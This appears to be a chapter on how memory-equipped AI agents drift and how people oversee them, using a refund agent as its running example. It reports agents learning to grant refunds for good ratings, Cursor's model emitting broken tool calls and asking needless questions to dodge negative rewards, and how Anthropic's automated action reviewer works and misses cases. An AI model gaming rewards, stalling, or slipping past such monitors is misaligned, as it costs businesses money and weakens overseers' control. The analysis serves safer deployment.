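Accuracy was lowest when the model could rewrite old lessons, and simply keeping the original records worked best. In other tests, the model merged lessons from different kinds of task and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, as in the gift-card note. It also learned too narrowly from repetitive tasks. After practising on one family of puzzles, it could still solve exact repeats but often failed on simple variations.

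Stronger models had the same problem. The researchers gave four models full control over their own memory for 400 steps, and all four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above its starting score. A business could miss the decline if it tested the memory for a week and then left it running.

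Keeping original records has drawbacks. The records grow without limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues expect that agents will eventually need to summarise them. They can also contain mistakes that agents later copy. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks when errors were added to its initial memory.

### Learning to please the customer

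An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate records if the feedback rewards the wrong behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent remembered its past actions and the ratings it received. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety score, previously stable, collapsed at round 60. The timing means little, because this was a simulation with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and each check used only ten test questions, but an agent that sees only ratings has no way to learn that refunds cost the shop money.

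The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a questionable action had received good feedback. None of the seven models tested chose a harmful action without the history, but with it they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced this to 51.4%, which is still far too high for an agent that pays out money.

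Weight updates can go wrong in the same way. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, turns its users' reactions into rewards and can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by producing broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A refund agent trained on customer ratings might learn to ask for another photo instead of refusing a claim.

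### Keeping the evidence behind a lesson

One way to limit bad lessons is to let the agent check where they came from. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, first examined how existing memory systems fail. They collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. They then used a language model to look for the causes, and it traced 184 of the failures to memory. In 70 of these the lesson was wrong, and in 41 the agent applied a valid lesson where it didn't belong. In the rest, the agent misused a lesson or overlooked a better one.

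Their system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the full record. It prompts the agent to open these when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. For the gift-card note, the full record would show that the employee was correcting the refund of a gift card, not of headphones bought with one.

The agent's average score across eight sets of tasks was 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with WikiTrace. Memory also made its results more consistent. On reruns, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved when it had no memory, compared with 4.5% when it had WikiTrace.

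The results for memory were much weaker on the customer-service tasks, which most resemble the refund agent's work. The agent scored 86.8% without memory, 82.5% with ExpeL and 88.2% with WikiTrace. The test has only 76 tasks, so WikiTrace's advantage over no memory is about one task. A shop with a short, clear refund policy may gain little from a learned memory, and could do better by having people turn corrections into instructions.

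### Drift from outside

An agent's behaviour can also change over time when nobody has corrected it or edited its instructions. Engineers call this unintended change "drift", and it often starts outside the agent.

The provider may replace the model with a new version. Tests by Yang and colleagues showed that a new version may fill gaps in the same instructions differently. For instance, the refund agent might stop refunding shipping.

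A tool can change too. Wang and colleagues list configuration changes among the causes of failed or unintended actions. Suppose the order database starts supplying a dispatch date instead of a delivery date. A conventional program that looks for the missing field will usually stop with an error, but the agent may count the 30-day refund period from the dispatch date. If the headphones left the warehouse 33 days ago and arrived 29 days ago, it will refuse a valid refund. Agents' ability to cope with renamed fields is usually an advantage, but here it hides the fact that the date now means something different.

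The agent's overall success rate can also change when the mix of requests shifts. If the agent handles 95% of damage claims correctly but only 70% of returned presents, and presents make up 5% of requests, the overall rate is about 94%. If presents rise to 40% of requests in January, the rate falls to 85%, although the agent handles each kind of request as well as before.

A developer can tell these causes apart by regularly running the agent on a fixed set of test cases. If the results change, the model or a tool has probably changed. If they stay the same while live results get worse, a change in the mix of requests is the more likely cause. If the provider offers dated versions of a model, the shop can also stay on one version until it has tested the next.

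More learning doesn't reliably correct drift. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of carrying experience between simulated trading tasks. In one test, the agents practised three times under one market rule and twice after it changed, and no method reliably replaced the old rule. In another test, which used new tasks similar to the practice ones, seven methods beat an agent that didn't learn. When the form of the market data or the other traders changed, four of those seven did worse than that agent. If the shop later decides to refund unused gift cards, its agent could likewise keep refusing those refunds because of the old note.

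### Controlling what an agent learns

In a conventional release, people review a change before it affects the program's behaviour. A programmer adds a condition for gift cards, a colleague reads it, and the tests run before the program treats customers differently. Conventional programs also work less well when outside services or customers change, but they don't write their own new rules. An agent with a memory can write a note at 10:00 and refuse a customer because of it at 10:05, before anyone has read the note.

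Developers can restore much of the usual order by treating each lesson as a small release. The system saves the lesson as a proposal, with a version number and a record of its origin:

```
{"id": "L-212", "version": 2, "status": "proposed",
 "lesson": "Do not refund purchases of gift cards. Orders paid for
            with a gift card follow the normal rules.",
 "source_run": "R-58121", "feedback_from": "employee",
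 "replaces": "L-212 version 1"}
```

The proposal then has to pass tests. The tests for this lesson should include a gift card purchase, broken headphones paid for with a gift card, and an order containing both a gift card and broken headphones. The original note, "Never refund gift cards", would pass the first test but probably fail the others. If the shop tested only the case that led to the correction, it would accept the faulty note.

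*SkillOpt* (2026) automates this kind of check. A model proposes small edits to a skill document, and the system accepts an edit only if the agent's score improves on tasks set aside for testing. It keeps a list of the edits it rejects. Across six benchmarks, the resulting skills raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy in direct chat by 23.5 points without changing the model's weights.

But a higher score can be luck. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time with or without an edit, and the shop runs each version once on 100 cases, the edited version will score higher about 45% of the time. A shop that tried ten useless edits would adopt four or five of them. *SAGE* (2026) also requires the improvement to be statistically significant. Comparing any two versions of an agent this way takes many more runs.

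The tests also need to cover what the agent could already do. In Lin and colleagues' trading experiments, *SkillOpt* was the only one of the nine methods that lost more of an earlier skill than the agent that didn't learn. The shop should therefore keep its old damage claims in the test set when it adds cases about gift cards. Weight updates need such tests too. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that Cursor runs each new model through test suites to catch regressions before deployment.

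Even with these checks, the shop will sometimes have to delete a lesson, and its effects may remain. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe how this can happen. A faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the system stores the record of that run, and the model later derives the same rule from the record. If the shop deletes the gift-card note but keeps 40 runs in which the agent refused such customers, the model may conclude from them that refusal is normal.

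Their remedy is to store only records of runs and their outcomes. When a new task arrives, the model may write guidance from the relevant records, but the system discards that guidance afterwards. In the four settings where they compared the two options directly, discarding the guidance gave success rates 3.3 to 28 percentage points higher than saving it. In a broader comparison over nine settings, their system averaged 59.9%, an agent with stored rules 49.0% and an agent without memory about 41%, so stored rules were still better on average than no memory. Errors can still spread through the records.

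To roll back a lesson properly, the shop needs to know which runs it influenced. The harness can save each run's trace with the identifiers of all the lessons in the model's input. If version 1 of L-212 turns out to be faulty, a developer can withdraw it, find every run that used it, and review or remove any later lessons based on those runs. The same search identifies the customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refused, so the shop can pay them.

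## How people reduce their checking as they gain experience

The people who supervise an agent also adapt. An employee at the shop might read every proposed refund closely in the first week, skim them by the third month and then turn off the approval requests. Until the requests were turned off, the shop's records would show that a person had approved every refund, so a manager might not notice that the employee was reviewing them less carefully.

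Most evidence on this comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. These come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and from the public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude.

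### What changes with experience

At the time of the study, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action. Users could turn off these prompts with full auto-approval, and could interrupt the agent at any moment. The study measures work in turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The "longest turns" below are at the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in 1,000 is longer.

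| Measure | Lower experience, earlier date or simpler task | Higher experience, later date or harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Longest turns | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 45 seconds |
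| API tool calls with human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

The first two rows include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. To reach 750 sessions by the time of the study, one of them had to average about five a day. The most experienced users were therefore unusually keen, and some may have been more trusting from the start.

The API figures compare tasks such as editing a line of code with tasks such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. It couldn't check the second explanation because it doesn't know how experienced API users are. Claude judged whether a person was involved and sometimes detected one where there was none, so both percentages are upper limits.

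Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). The agent typically took five actions after a prompt from a novice in the subject and 12 after one from an expert. Much of this difference comes from the kind of work and other characteristics of the session. With those held constant, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. "Expertise" here means knowledge of the task, not experience with the agent.

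### Deployment overhang

The February study concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If model capability alone determined their length, the length should have jumped with each new model. Steady growth suggests that users were also becoming more trusting or more ambitious, or that the product was improving.

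However, turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because it also depends on the model's speed and the task's difficulty. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users had doubled and partly because people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Neither change would mean that individual users trusted the agent less.

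The other argument draws on data from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models also improved over those months, and the figures don't show how much further the staff could have reduced their interventions before results suffered.

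### Why time horizons and turn lengths differ

The study also compares its turn lengths with a measure of capability from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. The first figure is human working time and the second is the agent's running time, so the gap between them does not by itself show that the agent could do much more on its own than it does now.

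METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

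METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates h for Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. If β were 1, the model would have an 80% chance of completing an 80-minute task and a 99% chance of completing a task of about three minutes. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation, because measuring reliability that high would take around 300 highly varied tasks of each length, as METR (2026) explains in a January note on the measure's limits.

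Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent took 40 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, its turn would last 40 minutes, and there would be no gap between the two figures to explain. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures aren't directly comparable, but still takes them together as a sign that people give models less freedom than they can handle. The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion.

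By METR's January figures, the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In May METR added a warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities models need for AI research are still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would still fail about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours.

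A 50% success rate also does not show whether the agent always fails on the same tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons also depend on the kind of work. According to METR, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations in the November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

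In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the extrapolations from a general index of model capability, so part of the gap may come from that step rather than from METR's own measurements. The comparison still suggests another explanation for short turns. Users may have correctly judged how far the agent can get on messy work. Coding probably has some overhang, because tests catch many mistakes, but none of these figures measures it.

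### Watching for trouble or no longer watching

Experienced users may auto-approve more and interrupt more because they supervise differently, which is the explanation Anthropic favours. On this view, new users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. A less reassuring explanation is that users tire of the approval prompts, stop reading them and eventually turn them off.

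The rise in interruptions is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the second reading, in which users stop paying attention altogether, because such users would interrupt less. But many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

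Interruptions also replace refusals. Suppose a new user sees five approval prompts in a turn and refuses 3% of them, the average rate that Anthropic later reported. If each refusal is independent, this user objects at least once in 14% of turns. If the user then turns on auto-approval and interrupts 9% of turns, they object less often than before, even though they interrupt more. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input however closely people watch.

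The study doesn't show which reading is right because it has no count of the harmful actions that users failed to stop. Both may be true of the same person, who might follow a database change closely and ignore the rest. The June study somewhat supports the idea that knowledgeable users know when to step in. Anthropic found that when sessions ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices'. But this measures whether people got the result they wanted, not whether they noticed a dangerous action along the way.

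The agent can also limit its own autonomy by asking questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence on customer-service tasks didn't distinguish when they were right from when they were wrong, which is a reason to share that caution.

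It is uncertain how far this applies to a refund agent. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls in the study, and customer service for a few per cent at most. A programmer can also test an agent's code before releasing it, whereas an employee who approves a wrong refund by mistake may be unable to stop it, because the money leaves immediately.

### What people do with approval prompts

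*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) provides more direct evidence. To support Anthropic's decision to stop asking most users for approval, it reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work.

The contrast suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command. People also have more to disagree with in a plan, since a safe plan may still not be what they want. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

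Users' settings show stronger signs of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts turned off. Some of the remaining prompts therefore went to people who had already decided they didn't want many.

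### The trial with 1,053 testers

Researchers can distinguish careful users from careless ones only by planting a command that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving the command had no effect.

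The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic's figures are enough to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone. The testers stopped 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both.

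Testers stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but careless testers could also be overrepresented in the late group, because people who click through prompts without reading them reach their 50th sooner. Placing the dangerous command at random would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did so.

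The testers weren't working on their own projects. A programmer who could lose a week's work has more reason to read a prompt and is more likely to recognise the name of an important file, so the detection rate on real projects may be higher than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, so the rate could also be lower. With 1,053 people, chance would shift the rate by only about two percentage points either way, so the uncertainty comes mainly from the study's design.

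Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if customers let its agent work for longer. The planted commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, and a model trained to recognise danger should do well on those, so the gap could be smaller with other commands. The trial gave each tester a single dangerous prompt, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands the automated reviewer would have blocked. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these objections are unlikely to reverse the result for people who click through prompts.

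The result is also relevant to the earlier dispute over experienced users, because it suggests that many of them gave up little protection when they stopped approving each step. However, the trial tested only people who approve actions one at a time, so it can't show how well people watch the agent after turning off the prompts.

If the shop's employees were as inattentive as the testers, they would catch about eight of the 60 wrong decisions in a week of 1,000 requests, or three if they were already tired. Employees who know the shop's policy might do far better. The shop could find out by occasionally putting a rule-breaking refund in the approval queue and cancelling it before any money moves.

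### How the automated reviewer works

Anthropic calls this way of running Claude Code "auto mode". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version, which handles each proposed action in up to three steps:

1. The harness immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and any action that a narrow rule of the user's permits. It ignores very broad rules while auto mode is on.
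2. It also allows edits to files inside the current project, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. It sends everything else to the automated reviewer, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

The reviewer is a language model with a list of more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as deleting data irreversibly or sending it outside the organisation. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, erring on the side of blocking. It reasons about the action at length only if this first pass flags it. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first pass wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second pass reduced this to 0.4%.

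The second pass also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user had authorised. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of them and the full process missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the full process runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A comparable mistake at the shop would be treating an employee's message "please sort this customer out" as permission for a $400 refund.

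The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removed the tool results because they can contain text from outsiders. But this means that if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a database or made it up.

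When the reviewer blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue. A false alarm therefore causes one retry rather than stopping the run. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user, it shuts down instead.

Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information, such as whether a destination for code is public or private. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer before and after these changes on artificial cases designed to be difficult. Anthropic reports that the share of these cases the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Administrators can also add fixed prohibitions that the reviewer cannot override.

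A shop couldn't copy this design unchanged. In Claude Code, the person who writes the request usually has the right to authorise the action, but a customer who writes "refund me $400" can't authorise a refund. The shop's reviewer would have to check the refund against the shop's policy and the order record, so it would need some of the tool results that Anthropic's reviewer is never given.

### Evidence from real sessions

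Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A rating of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

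Unlike the trial, these sessions involved real projects. But the users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and six in each group contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though both settings were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

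The figures show that manual approval doesn't prevent serious harm. They fit the trial's result but are weaker evidence because nobody assigned the sessions to one setting or the other.

### Current defaults and other developers

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator has set a different mode. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps on these plans would follow the next week. It promised to email administrators of its Enterprise plan before changing the default for their organisations. Users in the February study had to choose auto-approval, so its growth could be a sign of trust. Later growth in the use of auto mode is weaker evidence of trust, because some users may be in that mode only by default.

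OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products on 72 scenarios in which text from an outsider tries to misdirect the agent, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The scenarios had been tuned against an older Claude model not included in the comparison, and Anthropic notes that OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before the results came out. The test compared two automated systems and didn't measure whether Codex users read their prompts.

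Evidence on people's behaviour outside Anthropic is more limited. The February study cites Sarkar (2025), who found that experienced developers are more likely to accept code written by an agent. This matches the rise in auto-approval. However, acceptance rates have the same weakness as Anthropic's 97% figure, because experienced developers may get better code by giving better instructions.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who really does read every prompt. The shop might therefore let software check routine $20 refunds and ask its employees about a few large or unusual ones each day, with the order record in front of them. Employees may not read even these few prompts, but someone who sees five a day at least avoids the 50 in a row after which the testers had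 lost most of their remaining vigilance.

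## Rules for granting and withdrawing autonomy

When employees stop reading approval requests, an agent gains autonomy without anyone deciding to grant it. To reduce checking deliberately, a business has to define what the agent may do at each stage and what evidence would justify moving it to a stage with more or less autonomy.

### Five levels, named for the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They describe one research agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer. The table below adapts the levels to the refund agent and the $80 headphones, in a shop where staff approve refunds over $50.

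| Level | User's role | How the shop handles the headphones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee runs the case and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of the customer's emails |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent share the steps of a plan, and the employee can edit the agent's work or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the case but asks for the employee's judgement, for example on whether a crushed box counts as damage |
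| 4 | Approver | The agent decides on the refund and asks the employee only for a yes or no, because $80 is over the limit |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the refund, and the employee can only read the log or shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in the shop's case is the customer. Customers can't supervise their own refunds, so the shop has to give the user's role in the table to an employee instead.

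Level 5 is stricter than the everyday meaning of "fully autonomous", because the user cannot give the agent any input. A refund agent that hands difficult cases to staff is at level 4, even if it settles 95% of cases alone. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and for tasks so complex that human input would make the result worse.

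Levels 4 and 5 can differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none. An employee who approves everything therefore turns a level 4 agent into something like a level 5 agent, without any change to its design.

### Why the level belongs to a task

Autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, although capability limits which levels are sensible. The shop might keep a very capable agent at level 3 for suspected fraud, where a false accusation would be damaging, and let a much weaker agent tell customers where their parcels are without asking anyone first.

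For the same reason, the shop should set a level for each class of task instead of one for the whole agent. If the agent is much better at damage claims than at returned presents, a single level will be too strict for the claims or too loose for the presents.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) describes software that sorts each command a coding agent proposes into one of 33 classes. The 13 most severe classes, which include deleting data and changing access rights, never become eligible to run unattended. In a test with 53 add-on skills, the software interrupted the agent 170 times. Letting commands in the other 20 classes run unattended would have removed 145 of these interruptions (85%) and kept the 25 in the severe classes.

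Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify an agent's autonomy level. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent never acts above a certain level. The outside body, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit, would run its own private tests and issue a certificate for the highest level at which that agent may operate in that environment. The shop could still choose lower levels for particular tasks. A new tool or a new environment would invalidate the certificate, although renewal after a minor change could be quick.

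One proposed way to measure an agent's level of autonomy is to test it first without human help, then allow more help in each round until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. The level therefore depends partly on capability, because a weak agent will need more help than a strong one with the same design.

### How an agent moves up

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* doesn't set out when an agent should move from one level to another. *The Digital Apprentice*, by Weber and Taneja, provides such rules and applies them to each skill separately. An agent starts at "Pre-L0", where it only observes how people work. At L0 it writes drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them. At L1 its outputs are ready to carry out, but a person approves each one first. At L2 it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions. (These numbers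 don't match the five levels above. An L2 agent here is roughly at level 4.)

The main evidence is the correction rate. The system divides the agent's outputs for a skill into consecutive windows W of equal size and calculates

ρ(W) = outputs in W that a person had to correct / all outputs in W

The move from observation to L0 needs only a person's authorization. Each later promotion has these conditions:

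1. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
2. The rate is at or below a threshold.
3. If the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs in the window reaches a minimum score.
4. A person authorizes the promotion, and the system records this.

Suppose the shop uses windows of 50 refund decisions and a threshold of 10%. Reviewers correct 12 decisions in the first window, then 9, 6 and 4, so the correction rates are 24%, 18%, 12% and 8%. The first three windows are above the threshold, and none has a window three places earlier to compare with. The fourth is below the threshold, and its rate is lower than the first window's 24%. If the scorer's results are also good enough, a manager may now promote the agent, but doesn't have to.

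Four corrections in 50 are weak evidence, though. The 95% interval around that 8% runs from about 3% to 19%, and an agent that really gets 15% of cases wrong has a 22% chance of meeting the 10% threshold in any one window. The first condition would also prevent an agent that needs no corrections from the start from ever moving up, because its rate can never be lower than it was three windows earlier. The shop could fix this by accepting several low windows in a row as an alternative to a falling rate.

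### If reviewers notice only half the errors

If reviewers notice only half of the agent's errors, the recorded rate in the fourth window is still 8%, but the actual rate is 16%. The agent so qualifies for promotion with an error rate well above the threshold. With 1,000 requests a week, the shop would have 160 wrong decisions instead of the 80 it expected.

A gradual loss of attention among reviewers is worse because the agent appears to be improving. Suppose it gets 24% of cases wrong in every window. Reviewers notice all the errors in the first window, three-quarters in the second, half in the third and a third in the fourth. The recorded error rates are again 24%, 18%, 12% and 8%, so the agent qualifies without having improved.

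*The Digital Apprentice* acknowledges this weakness and recommends monitoring the reviewers too. The problem also affects demotion. The system automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate exceeds a second limit or its inputs look too unfamiliar. But at L2 people look only at exceptions, so the rate may fall because fewer people are checking. To keep the rate meaningful, the shop would have to keep reviewing a random sample, perhaps one refund in ten.

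The paper's pilot doesn't test any of these rules, because it includes no promotions or demotions. It used 40 to 60 prompts in each part and had one language model grade another's advice on six qualities, such as whether it gave a clear next step. The average score was 0.717 when the agent could only search a professional's documents, and 0.957 after the system had turned those documents into explicit guidance on method and style. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The scores predate any human review, and the paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests. The pilot therefore shows that such a system can measure and adjust quality by a model's standards.

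### Independent checks and team decisions

In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar (2026) propose gates on coding agents' autonomy that depend less on reviewers' attention. The autonomy levels run from L0, where the agent only suggests code, to L4, where it merges and deploys code unattended. At L2, a developer reviews only doubtful work. To reach that level, the agent must support each claim of a finished task with an independent check or flag the claim as unverified. It must also keep the amount of unchecked work below a target and leak no credentials. L4 adds signed records of each file's origin and automatic demotion if results get worse.

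An independent check could be a test or a run of the changed program after the agent's last edit. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be to check the payment record after the agent reports a refund. This would catch a refund that never went through, but not one the customer shouldn't have received.

Khan and Kumar measured how far one agent was from meeting these gates, using 45 working sessions of a single developer. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which the agent edited code ended without a check after the last edit (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%). Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as complete after editing, 42.2% had a check between the edit and the completion mark, compared with the 95% they propose for L3. The developer may have tested some of the rest by hand. Their prototype records only that a check ran, not whether it passed, so a failed test would currently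 count in the agent's favour.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) leaves the team to decide how much autonomy an agent gets. The team records a level of autonomy for each class of work and keeps old versions of the record. In the paper's example, routine updates to software libraries run unattended. The agent also builds an ordinary new feature, a refund function, autonomously, but it must ask about gaps in the specification and submit evidence at the end. Changes to login code need an approved plan and a review of each step. The team later reconsiders these levels, after a quarter without problems in library updates and two login changes that raised serious questions.

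| Scheme | Evidence for more autonomy | Who grants it | How it ends | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates (Feng and colleagues) | The developer's case and private tests | An outside body | The agent or its environment changes | Nothing yet |
| *The Digital Apprentice* | A low and falling correction rate | A person in the organisation | Automatically, above a limit | Scoring and adjusting quality, but not promotion |
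| Soei (Khan and Kumar) | Independent checks of finished work | Not specified beyond meeting the gate | Automatically, when a measure passes its limit | Measuring past sessions, but not the gates |
| Recorded decisions (Díaz and colleagues) | The team's experience with each class of work | The team | The team revises the record | Nothing yet, since the examples are invented |

The email agent that Cheng and colleagues take through stages of autonomy is also an illustration, not a deployed system. None of this work compares agents given more autonomy under a rule with agents given it without one, so it can't show that the rules prevent harm.

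### How many clean runs a promotion takes

A quarter without trouble may sound reassuring, but if it included only ten updates, the team has learned little. Suppose an agent fails each run with probability ε, independently of the others. It then has a probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ of completing n runs without a failure. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05

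For ten clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9%. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would complete ten clean runs in 5.6% of attempts, so ten runs aren't enough to rule out such an agent. The bound is not the chance that the next run will fail.

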